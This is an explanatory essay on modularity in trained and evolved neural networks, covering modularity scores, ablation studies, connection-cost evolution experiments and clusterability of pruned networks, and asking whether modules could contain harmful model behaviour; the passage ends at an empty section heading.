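# Modularity in trained neural networks: where it comes from and whether it can contain misbehaviour

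## What counts as a module, and what containment would require

A trained neural network is modular when parts of it do separate jobs and depend little on one another. The idea comes from engineering and biology, where one part of a system can often fail without the rest failing too. Few neural networks have such parts by design. Engineers choose a layout and a training procedure, the procedure sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and only experiments can show whether the result divides into modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) challenges the common view that learned weights have no structure a person could make out.

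Modularity matters for AI safety because a language model can acquire harmful behaviour or dangerous knowledge during training. If either were contained in a module, developers could switch that module off and keep the rest of the model. Whether they can do this depends on what produces modules and on what "module" means, since a network can be modular in one accepted sense and not in another.

### Units, weights and training

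A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit has an activity, a number that depends on the input. The network computes a unit's activity by multiplying the activities of the units feeding into it by weights, adding the products, and passing the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they stay the same from one input to the next. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network of this kind in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next.

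Training sets the weights. It begins with random values and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure repeats this many thousands of times. Nothing in the rule refers to parts or jobs, so a division into modules has to come from somewhere else, such as the structure of the data or a pressure that the designers add.

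Regularisation adds a term to the loss that depends on the weights themselves. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda \sum w^2$ and an L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum |w|$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. They act differently on small weights. Under L2 the push towards zero is $2\lambda w$, so a weight of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the push that a weight of 1 gets, and tends to stay small but nonzero. Under L1 the push is $\lambda$ whatever the size of the weight, so a connection that does too little to reduce the loss goes all the way to zero. L1 therefore makes the network sparse, but not necessarily modular, because the penalty doesn't depend on where the remaining connections are.

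### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain the design through the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token position and updates layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP layer. An attention head gathers information from the current and earlier positions and adds its result to the stream at the current position. The MLP layer works on that one position alone and adds a result of its own. For layer $l$,

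$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into scores for the next token. Because each component adds its output to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write those scores as a sum with one term per head and one per MLP layer.

The sum separates only the direct contributions of heads and MLP layers. The output of an early head also feeds into every later layer, so the sum doesn't show that these components are separate modules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, and that investigators have to look elsewhere for the boundaries between modules.

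Developers usually adapt a finished model to a new purpose rather than train another from scratch. Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on a smaller, more specific set of examples and may change every weight in the model. An adapter takes fewer resources to train because it is a small set of new weights, and the original ones stay fixed. In the common low-rank form, the new weights form two thin matrices whose product is added to an existing large matrix. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix together have only 16,000. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. An adapter is therefore removable by design, but it may perform several functions at once, or only part of the one its developers intended.

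### Modules in the wiring

Structural modularity depends only on a network's connections. A network is structurally modular when its units form groups with dense connections within them and sparse connections between them. To measure this, researchers treat the network as a graph, with a node for each unit and a link for each connection. Filan and colleagues use the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the link, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. Their definition doesn't use the training data or the units' activations.

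A division of a network into modules should be judged by whether fewer links cross between groups than expected by chance. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, shows why counting the crossing links is not enough. Putting all nodes in one group gives the lowest possible count, zero, but is useless for finding modules. If that division is ruled out, the lowest count often comes from separating a single node from the rest.

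The modularity score Q makes this comparison. It became familiar in neural-network research through work on evolved networks that paid a cost for each connection. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give it in a form that, with the letters slightly changed, reads

$$Q = \sum_{s}\left[\frac{L_s}{m} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

The sum runs over the groups. $L_s$ is the number of links inside group $s$, $m$ is the number of links in the whole network, and $d_s$ is the total degree of the group's nodes, where a node's degree is the number of links attached to it. So $L_s/m$ is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The squared term is the share expected if link ends were paired at random. Every link has two ends, so the network has $2m$ ends, and a fraction $d_s/2m$ of them belong to the group. The probability that both ends of a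 random link belong to the group is that fraction squared.

Take two groups of four nodes. Within each group every node has a link to every other, which gives six links per group, and a single link joins the groups. Then $m = 13$, and the degrees in each group add up to $2 \times 6 + 1 = 13$, so

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{6}{13} - \left(\frac{13}{26}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.42.$$

Now let six links join the groups instead of one. The total rises to $m = 18$, each group has a summed degree of 18, and

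$$Q = 2\left[\frac{6}{18} - \left(\frac{18}{36}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.17.$$

The groups are as dense inside as before. Only the traffic between them has changed.

An undivided network scores 0, and a division into $g$ equal groups cannot score above $1 - 1/g$, so the maximum for two groups is 0.5. Fortunato and Barthélemy note that people usually read a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules. They warn that random graphs can also reach very high values through fluctuations, so a score means little until it is compared with the score of a random graph of the same size. Choosing the division with the highest Q can also miss the real groups. They describe a ring of 30 clusters, each of five fully connected nodes, with single links between neighbouring clusters. Dividing the ring into its 30 clusters scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters into 15 pairs scores 0.888. The problem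 gets worse as the network grows relative to its modules.

Work on larger trained networks often uses the normalised cut instead. For each group one divides the total weight of the links leaving the group by the summed degree of its nodes, and then adds up the results:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{s} \frac{\text{weight of links leaving group } s}{d_s}.$$

Lower values mean more separable groups. In the example above, one link between the groups gives an n-cut of $1/13 + 1/13 \approx 0.15$, and six links give $6/18 + 6/18 \approx 0.67$. (When two groups have equal summed degree, as here, $Q = (1 - \text{n-cut})/2$, so each measure determines the other.) The value grows with the number of groups. Filan and colleagues divide their networks into twelve groups, so the highest possible n-cut is 12, and their multilayer perceptrons score between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

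They also use a control that is relevant to any claim about structure in trained networks. A few large weights among many small ones can make a network look clustered, wherever the large ones are. So they make 50 copies of the trained network, shuffle the weights within each layer of each copy, and compare the original with the copies. If the original has a lower cut, this shows that the arrangement of the weights matters and not just their sizes.

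### Modules by what they do

Functional modularity means that different parts of a network support different tasks. Dense wiring within a group of units does not establish it, because a weight measures only how strongly one unit can affect another, not which task the effect serves. For example, two densely wired groups could each do half of every task and pass their results across a few links.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) demonstrates this in a network with two groups of 25 units, each densely connected inside. Each group received an image of a different handwritten digit. The right answer depended on recognising a digit and on whether the two digits had the same parity, so the obvious division of labour was for each group to read its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction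 $p$ of possible connections between the groups, which fixes the score at $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$. Even when Q was above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, the groups specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum of 0.5. In an earlier study with 100 units per group, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), two of three measures of specialisation did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49. These are toy networks, and the threshold may well be different in others, but they show that a score like the 0.42 computed above is compatible with two groups that do much the same work.

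To find out what a part does, researchers disable it and measure what fails, a method called ablation. In a transformer, this can be as simple as multiplying a component's output by zero. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to the output of a head or an MLP layer before it reaches the residual stream, at every token position, and leaves all the weights unchanged. As a control, it also ablates components chosen at random from outside the twenty that rank highest on its measure. Without such a control, a drop in performance may show only that networks perform worse when damaged.

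In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the units of image-recognition networks and tested the clusters by ablation. They reason from an ideal case in which every sub-task is necessary and is carried out by a single group that does nothing else, so removing any such group must harm performance. They silenced each cluster in turn and compared the damage with that from silencing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The clusters were more likely than chance to be important, but they were not always more important than the random groups on average. Wiring is therefore a fairly weak clue to which units do which job. If silencing a group does no harm, the group does not fit the ideal case. It may have no job, or another group may do the same job.

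The measured effect of disabling a part depends on how it is disabled. Researchers can set its output to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or replace it with its value on an unrelated input. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that zeroing changes the size of the residual stream more than other methods do, and that ablating one head in the last layer can shrink it by around 5 per cent. Some of the measured harm may therefore come from giving the rest of the model activations of an unfamiliar size, rather than from losing what the head was doing.

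If disabling part A of a model ruins its arithmetic but spares its spelling, A may do arithmetic, or arithmetic may be fragile and suffer from almost any damage. A double dissociation addresses the second possibility by also finding a part B, where disabling B harms spelling but spares arithmetic. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience and turn it into an index. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results set to zero. In an invented example, disabling A lowers arithmetic by 60 points and spelling by 10, while disabling B lowers spelling by 50 points and arithmetic by 20, so the index is $50 - 20 = 30$ points, or 0.30. Béna and Goodman caution that in brain research even double dissociations can mislead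 about causes when they rest on single lesions.

### Modules that are not groups of units

So far every part has been a set of units, but a part can also be a pattern of activity across units. Imagine two units that together carry two quantities, $a$ and $b$, with the first unit's activity equal to $a + b$ and the second's to $a - b$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the activities are 4 and 2. Later layers can recover $a$ as half the sum of the activities and $b$ as half the difference. Each unit carries both quantities, so silencing the first unit spoils both. The activities become 0 and 2, from which later layers would recover $a$ as 1 and $b$ as −1. Subtracting the units' average activity, 3, from each unit instead removes what they have in common. The activities become 1 and −1, from which later layers would recover $a$ as 0 and $b$ as 1, so this ablation deletes $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged.

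"What the two units have in common" is a direction in their joint activity. A subspace is a set of such directions, and in a real layer it may involve hundreds or thousands of units without lining up with any of them. Saha and colleagues rank definitions of modularity by strictness. The strictest requires separate jobs to use separate units. A looser one lets us rotate the joint activity before looking for separate parts, and the loosest lets us apply any invertible linear transformation within certain bounds. Some of their networks have clear modules of subspaces but no modules of units.

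The structural measures Q and the normalised cut operate on a graph of units. In the two-unit example, both units would have links to everything that uses $a$ and everything that uses $b$, so the graph would look thoroughly mixed. A low Q is therefore no evidence against subspace modules, and a high Q doesn't prove that a network has functional ones. Looser definitions carry a different risk, because a search with more freedom has more chances to find a separation that fits only the data it searched. Saha and colleagues therefore test their subspaces on held-out data. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) similarly treats the choice among single activities, directions and whole components as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify.

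### Four tests of containment

A module that holds misbehaviour is useful for safety only if switching it off works, which can mean several separate things. The four tests below are for comparing the cases that follow, but they are not an established standard in the field.

- **Removal.** How much of the misbehaviour goes when the part is off? The comparison should include a random part of the same size.
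- **Damage.** What else does the model lose?
- **Unlabelled forms.** Developers locate or create the part with examples that they have recognised as bad. Does switching it off also remove related misbehaviour that nobody had marked?
- **Persistence.** Does the behaviour stay away when the model undergoes further training with the part still off?

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 40 of every 100 test conversations. Its developers collect labelled examples of this advice, find a set of attention heads that seems responsible, and disable those heads. The numbers in the table are also invented.

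| Test | What the developers measure | Heads on | Heads off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Dangerous medical advice | 40% | 2% | Pass |
| Damage | School mathematics answered correctly | 80% | 55% | Fail |
| Unlabelled forms | Dangerous financial advice, never labelled | 30% | 28% | Fail |
| Persistence | Dangerous medical advice after further training on harmless text | 39% | 36% | Fail |

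The other rows give reasons to doubt that the ablation eliminated 95 per cent of the misbehaviour, as the top row alone would suggest. The fall in mathematics casts doubt on that figure because a model that has become worse at everything will also give less coherent advice, including dangerous advice. The result for financial advice suggests that the heads were tied more to medicine than to a general tendency to give dangerous advice. The return to 36 per cent after further training on harmless text shows that the rest of the network kept most of what it needed to produce the behaviour, because that text contained no dangerous advice to learn from.

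Testing persistence takes more care when the further training does contain bad examples. Almost any model will learn a behaviour from enough demonstrations, so the behaviour's return proves little by itself. A better test compares the ablated model with one that never had the behaviour. If both need about the same number of examples to learn it, the disabled part probably held most of what produced the behaviour. If the ablated model needs far fewer, much of the behaviour was outside that part.

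Improving the result on one test can also worsen the result on another. Disabling more of the network tends to remove more of the misbehaviour and catch more unlabelled forms, but it also does more damage to the model's other abilities. Disabling every part would stop all misbehaviour, but the model would no longer do anything. A result on one test is therefore hard to interpret without the others. No test has a single pass mark either, since a 2 per cent rate may be tolerable for rude replies and far too high for working instructions for a weapon.

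## Evolved networks that pay for their connections

Many biological networks are modular, including brains, metabolic pathways and networks of interacting genes, and biologists disagree about why. One explanation is that modules are a by-product of natural selection for fewer and shorter connections. An animal must grow each nerve fibre, maintain it and supply energy for its signals. Longer fibres need more material and energy, and signals take longer to travel along them. Natural selection should therefore favour animals that manage with less wiring, and this could produce modules even if modularity itself brought no advantage.

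Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this explanation in simulated evolution. They trace the idea to the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899, and cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep their total wiring short, either by having few long connections or by placing neurons well. The case is weaker for genes and proteins, which have no wires. They suggest that connections may have drawbacks there too. For example, DNA has room for only so many regulators near a gene, and extra interactions may slow a signalling pathway. They leave the evidence for these drawbacks to future work.

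### The retina task

The main task uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each pixel is on or off, which gives 256 possible patterns. Some four-pixel patterns count as objects, and the set of objects differs slightly between the two sides. The network has to detect whether both sides contain an object. Whether a side contains an object depends only on that side's pixels, so the task splits into two smaller tasks and a final step that combines their results.

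The networks have three hidden layers, with at most eight, four and two units, and a single output unit. Connections run only from one layer to the next, so there can be at most 106 of them. Each weight is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and each unit has a threshold $b$, a whole number between −2 and 2. The output of unit $j$ is

$$y_j = \tanh\Big(20\,\big(\textstyle\sum_i w_{ij}\,y_i + b_j\big)\Big).$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the factor of 20 makes it so steep that it works almost like a switch. The answer is yes if the output unit's value is zero or more, and no otherwise.

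Clune and colleagues evolve their networks instead of training them by gradient descent. They begin with 1,000 random networks and run evolution for 25,000 generations. The algorithm repeatedly draws two networks at random and copies the better one with random mutations. Each copy has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection and the same chance of losing one. On average, two of its weights move up or down a step, and each threshold has a 1 in 24 chance of moving a step.

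In the performance-alone condition, the algorithm prefers the network that classifies more of the 256 patterns correctly. In the other condition, it also considers connection cost, which is the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. The inputs and the output have fixed positions, and the hidden units are placed where they make this sum smallest. The algorithm considers cost in only a quarter of the comparisons, chosen at random, because Clune and colleagues wanted performance to matter more. In those comparisons, a network wins if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. If neither wins, the algorithm picks the one whose combination of scores is less common in the population. The results also held when the algorithm considered cost in every comparison.

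### What the cost changed

Clune and colleagues ran each condition 50 times and analysed the best network from each run. To measure how quickly networks adapted to a new task, they collected another 50 networks per condition that performed their original task perfectly. They then switched networks that had evolved to detect whether both sides had an object to detecting whether either side did, and vice versa.

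| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves the left task perfectly and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of patterns classified correctly | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
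| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The rise in Q is large, but Béna and Goodman's groups specialised only weakly at similar scores. The second and third rows are more informative because they test whether the groups match the two halves of the task. No network evolved for performance alone passed either check. With a connection cost, 56 per cent of runs put the left and right inputs in different groups, so the cost made the expected division common but did not guarantee it. Clune and colleagues did not test the groups by ablation in these comparisons.

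A score of 0.98 means about five wrong answers in 256, and most networks evolved without a penalty on connections never eliminated those errors. Clune and colleagues suggest that the penalty improved performance because networks with fewer connections have fewer weights to get right. They also suggest that a mutation in a modular network does less damage because its effects stay within one part.

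The same property helps to explain the fast adaptation. In an ideal modular network, one unit in the last hidden layer outputs 1 if the left side has an object and −1 if it doesn't, and the other unit does the same for the right. If both connect to the output unit with weight 1 and its threshold is −1, the output unit computes a sum of 1 when both sides have an object, −1 when one does and −3 when neither does, so the answer is yes only in the first case. Raising the threshold to 0 changes the sums to 2, 0 and −2. Zero counts as yes, so the network now detects an object on either side. This change takes one mutation, which should occur in about 1 in 48 copies, or around twenty times in a generation of 1,000. A network that mixes the two sides throughout may need many coordinated changes.

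The connection cost stayed in force after the task changed, so the faster group had both a modular starting point and continuing pressure to limit its connections. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to its speed.

### Why removing connections leaves two groups

The retina task doesn't need all 106 possible connections. Suppose a network has them all, and we divide its units down the middle, with half of each hidden layer on either side and the output on the left. Exactly 53 connections cross the division, as expected by chance, so the formula for Q gives almost zero.

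The task needs only one of these crossings. To recognise a pattern on the left, the network has to combine left pixels with one another, so a connection from a right pixel doesn't help. The two sides have to meet only at the output, where one connection brings in the answer from the right. Deleting the other 52 crossings leaves 54 connections, including all the wiring within each half, and raises Q to about 0.48.

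Evolution has to separate the two halves one mutation at a time. The random starting networks contain many crossings, or connections between the halves. As the weights evolve, some crossings become harmless because they have no effect on the answer or because other connections cancel them out. When selection is based on performance alone, a copy that loses a harmless crossing scores no better than its parent, so its descendants have no advantage and later mutations can put the crossing back. With a connection cost, the copy with fewer connections wins some comparisons, so harmless crossings disappear over many generations. Deleting a connection that a half needs to recognise its pattern lowers performance, and such copies usually lose. The cost therefore removes more connections between the halves than within them, although its calculation does not distinguish left from right.

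This account depends on networks being able to solve the task without being modular, since otherwise selection for performance alone would produce modularity. To check this, Clune and colleagues ran a separate search for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and Q. They found networks that solved the task perfectly at many combinations, including some with high cost and low Q. Among the perfect networks with the lowest costs, lower cost went with higher Q.

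### Length, number and other explanations

In the main experiment, neighbouring pixels belong to the same half of the task. A cost on length favours connections between neighbours whatever the task is, so the layout of the retina alone could have produced the two groups. Two controls count against this. In one, the cost was the number of connections, and both Q and performance were again significantly higher than when networks were selected for performance alone. In the other, Clune and colleagues kept the length cost but shuffled the positions of the inputs at the start of each run, so the left pixels were no longer grouped together. Median Q was still 0.35, which was not significantly different from the unshuffled version.

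They also replaced the connection cost with a random number, to check whether any second objective would do, and found lower Q and performance than with the real cost. In another control, they selected only for performance but made mutations up to ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. The networks became neither sparser nor more modular, so mutations that delete connections are not enough without selection for lower connection cost.

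Another control weakens the link between Q and the task. Clune and colleagues evolved networks to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, a task that requires information from the whole retina and has no natural division. The connection cost raised Q here too, although less than on the divided task. Even among randomly generated networks that solved nothing, those with lower connection costs tended to have higher Q. Some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 probably comes from sparse wiring itself, and the task then influences where the groups form.

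That influence was clearer on a second set of tasks, built from the function "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single network had to compute five of these functions at once, each from its own pair of inputs. Nearly every run produced a separate module for each function when connections were penalised, but almost none did otherwise.

### The rival account: goals that change

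Before these experiments, the leading explanation for modularity was a changing environment. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) devised the retina task and evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. Under a fixed goal, their networks were not modular. They then alternated between two goals, detecting an object on both sides and detecting an object on either side. These goals share the sub-goals of recognising a left object and a right object, and differ only in how the answers are combined. Under these "modularly varying goals", the networks developed one module per side and a small final part that changed with each switch.

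Modules bring a direct advantage here because a network with separate modules has to change only its final part after a switch. The networks that need the fewest mutations to meet the new goal leave the most descendants, so repeated switches favour modular networks. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reports that goals varying at random did not produce modules in Kashtan and Alon's simulations, so the shared sub-goals matter as well as the change. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that, in a model simple enough to solve exactly, varying goals produce modules and speed up evolution, and modularity declines once the goals stop varying.

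Clune and colleagues accept that changing goals can produce modules, but object that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough. They cite one piece of evidence in Kashtan and Alon's favour, that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks. But selection for adaptability brings benefits only in the long run, whereas a connection that uses a lot of resources is a disadvantage immediately.

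Clune and colleagues compared a connection cost with changing goals on the retina task. With a fixed goal, a connection cost produced about as much modularity as goals that changed at the most effective rate, and significantly more than goals that changed slowly. Using both together gave the highest Q. They therefore suggest that the two may work in sequence. Selection for adaptability can't favour modular networks until some are modular enough to adapt faster, and a connection cost could supply these first modules.

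### Attempts to reproduce the effect of changing goals

Clune and colleagues' comparison partly replicated Kashtan and Alon's result, because their networks also became modular under changing goals. In 2022, a small team interested in AI safety tried to repeat the neural-network half of Kashtan and Alon's study but got non-modular networks under both fixed and changing goals. Varying the mutation rate, the population size and the rule for choosing parents made no difference. The attempt was informal and used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the original study, and the team had not tried the logic circuits.

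The team suggested that their algorithm may have been unable to find modular solutions. Alternatively, with only two alternating goals, evolution may have found networks finely tuned to that one switch, which could adapt even faster than modular ones. Given the second explanation, a better experiment would use goals that keep the same sub-goals but never repeat, so that no network can specialise in a particular switch.

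There is very little evidence about varying goals under gradient descent. In one small informal test, a network saw two handwritten digits side by side and learned to predict either their sum or a weighted sum $ax + by$ whose weights kept changing during training. The experimenter then swapped one digit and measured the change in the network's activity relative to the size of that activity. If the network had a separate part for each digit, much of the activity should stay the same. The average change was 0.68 for the fixed sum and about 0.55 for the varying one, over roughly four runs each, though some runs with the varying sum failed to learn anything. The experimenter was not satisfied with the measure. The result is weak evidence that varying goals reduce mixing between the digits, and it doesn't establish that the network had modules.

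Models of gene networks give mixed results as well. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, selected networks of genes to produce new patterns of activity in addition to old ones, and modularity rose as a by-product. They argue that modules reduce interference between groups of genes that have to behave differently. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* finds that selection for two patterns raises modularity more in sparser networks, which fits the idea that sparse connections and a divided task reinforce each other. But *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that modularity did not increase when the target pattern alternated over time, so alternation alone is evidently not enough. This held for every combination of parameters tried, even in a version where only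 half of the genes took part. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists a noisy translation from genes to network as another pressure that has produced modules in simulation.

### How far the result carries

The retina networks have at most 15 units besides their inputs, and larger networks might behave differently. *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size* (Tosh and McNally, 2015) compared fixed wiring plans at 25 and 145 nodes. The modular network performed worse than one of the two non-modular networks at 25 nodes, but better than both at 145. If modules improve performance in large networks, evolution might produce them without a penalty on connections.

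Tosh (2016), in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, tested this by letting the wiring of the large network evolve. The network began with all 4,608 possible connections between inputs and hidden units, and selection depended on performance alone. After 10,000 generations it was no more modular than randomised versions of itself. Tosh's explanation is that small mutations lead to non-modular networks that no further small mutation improves, even though better modular ones exist. The outcome was the same when lost connections could not return. Evolution that copied whole sub-networks looked more promising. None of these simulations penalised connections, so they support Clune and colleagues' finding about performance alone in a larger network but leave open whether a penalty would produce modules in a network of that size.

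A more serious limitation is the use of tasks with built-in divisions. The retina task's designers knew which pixels belonged together, and so knew what a successful division would look like. Few real tasks have such a boundary. Predicting the next word of a text may draw on grammar, facts and tone at once, and the connections that remain under a cost could then run between any groups one might choose. Clune and colleagues found that Q rose even on the undivided task, but this shows only that the wiring became more clustered. They also mention that another group found the same effect of a connection cost when evolving the layout of computer chips. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, a follow-up by Mengistu, Huizinga, Mouret and Clune (2016), found that a connection cost produced nested modules, but its tasks also had built-in divisions, with sub-tasks nested inside one another.

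The search method may also matter. A mutation deletes a connection outright, and selection then compares the whole network with its rivals. Gradient descent has no such step and would need something like an L1 penalty to remove connections. Clune and colleagues got similar results with real-valued instead of integer weights, but they still changed the weights by mutation. They cite two earlier studies of networks that learn, with conflicting results. Jacobs and Jordan (1992) found that favouring short connections during learning made a network more modular, but Bullinaria (2001) failed to reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

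## Networks trained without any pressure towards modules

The older view was that ordinary training by gradient descent doesn't produce modules. Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, calls it well known that hidden-layer processing tends to become fully distributed, meaning the same hidden units serve every task.

Even when a task divides obviously in two, separate hidden units for each part can help under one loss function and not under another. The argument for separate units is that when one unit serves two outputs, their errors can push its incoming weights in opposite directions. Bullinaria answers that an efficient learning algorithm should cope with such conflicts anyway. He trained simulated networks by gradient descent to identify both the shape and the position of an object, which could be any of nine shapes in any of nine positions on a small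 grid. Simulated evolution determined how many of each network's 18 hidden units served one task or both. With squared error as the loss, the networks evolved separate units for each task. With cross-entropy, another standard loss, they evolved shared units and learned faster.

### Clusters in the weights

Bullinaria's claim is about what the units do, but the connections between them could still form groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of the clusterability paper by Filan and colleagues, tests this in MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 units. The networks learned to classify small greyscale images of handwritten digits, clothing or photographed objects. After 20 passes through the data, training continued with pruning, which set weak connections to zero until 90 per cent of the weights were zero. The paper used pruning because Clune and colleagues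 had suggested that pressure for fewer connections causes modularity, so the training was not entirely ordinary.

With about 1,800 units, including the inputs, nobody can try every division into groups. Spectral clustering finds a good one without trying them all. It gives each unit $i$ a number $x_i$, chosen to make the following ratio small:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i\, x_i^2}$$

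Here $A_{ij}$ is the absolute weight between units $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ is the total absolute weight of unit $i$'s connections. The ratio increases a lot when two strongly connected units have different numbers, so the algorithm gives them similar ones. Giving every unit the same number makes the ratio zero but doesn't separate the units into groups. The algorithm therefore also finds the next best sets of numbers, each independent of the earlier ones. These sets are eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the weights. To find four groups, the algorithm uses four sets, which give each unit four coordinates. A standard clustering procedure then groups units whose coordinates are close together.

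The 2020 experiments compared the normalised cut of the resulting groups with that of 320 copies of the same network whose weights had been shuffled. Half of the networks were trained with dropout, which sets the activity of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step.

| Images | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
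| Digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Objects | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Objects | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

The differences are statistically clear in most rows, but they are small. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, which put this share at about 60 per cent. In the row with the lowest cut, it was still 43 per cent. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as rather monolithic in absolute terms.

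The networks trained on photographs of objects are a counterexample. Of the ten trained without dropout, five were less clusterable than every one of their own shuffles. These ten networks also classified only 42 per cent of new photographs correctly, so comparing them with the networks trained on the other two kinds of image means comparing networks with very different accuracy. Filan and colleagues report similar results when they divided each network into four, seven or ten groups, but with two groups, no network trained on digits or clothing was significantly clusterable.

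### What pruning, dropout and learning contribute

Pruning lowers the cut even when a network has learned nothing. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes networks trained on 60,000 images of random pixels, with random labels that the networks could not learn. Without dropout, their mean cut was 2.34 before pruning, within the range of untrained networks, and 2.09 after. The shuffled copies had a cut of 2.08, so sparsity alone accounts for the fall.

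The result changed when there were only 3,000 random images, few enough for the networks to memorise the labels. All ten networks without dropout did so, and after pruning each had a lower cut than all of its shuffles, with a mean of 1.88 against 2.01 for the shuffles. Before pruning, their cut was 2.46, no lower than in untrained networks. Learning had affected which connections survived and how strong they were, but the groups were detectable only after pruning removed the other connections. Clusters in the wiring therefore do not require a task with natural parts, since they also appeared in networks that had memorised arbitrary labels.

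Another control shuffled only the weights that survived pruning and left the pattern of connections intact. These copies had lower cuts than fully shuffled ones, but higher cuts than the trained networks. The clusters therefore depend both on which connections survive and on where the strong weights are among them.

As a baseline for a later experiment, Filan and colleagues trained ten smaller MLPs on shrunken images of digits and divided each network's neurons into twelve groups. Before pruning, the mean cut was 10.02, compared with 10.04 in the shuffled copies, and only two of the ten networks had a lower cut than all 50 of their shuffles. By this measure, ordinary training had left the wiring of these small networks almost indistinguishable from a random arrangement of the same weights. After pruning, the mean cut was 7.11, compared with 7.43 in the shuffled copies, and four of the ten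 networks had a lower cut than all of their shuffles.

Dropout had a stronger effect. Networks trained with it had clearly lower cuts on all three kinds of image, both before and after pruning. This was also less expected, because a unit that cannot rely on any particular neighbour might spread its connections widely, which should blur the groups. The 2020 paper does not establish why dropout had this effect.

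Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, gave less consistent results. Filan and colleagues found that pruning did not make small ones more clusterable than their shuffles. A larger network trained on photographs of objects was usually more clusterable than its shuffles only when trained with both dropout and pruning. But six standard image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all had lower cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. The L1 penalty, another way to make networks sparse, had irregular effects. Pressure towards sparsity therefore doesn't reliably cluster a network's weights, and some large networks are clusterable without pruning.

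Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters reflect separate computations. They trained MLPs on pairs of digits shown side by side. In one task, both digits were the same and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the network had to give the last digit of the two digits' sum, which should favour processing the two halves separately. The sum task produced networks that were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, but their cuts were not lower in absolute terms.

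### What happens when clusters are disabled

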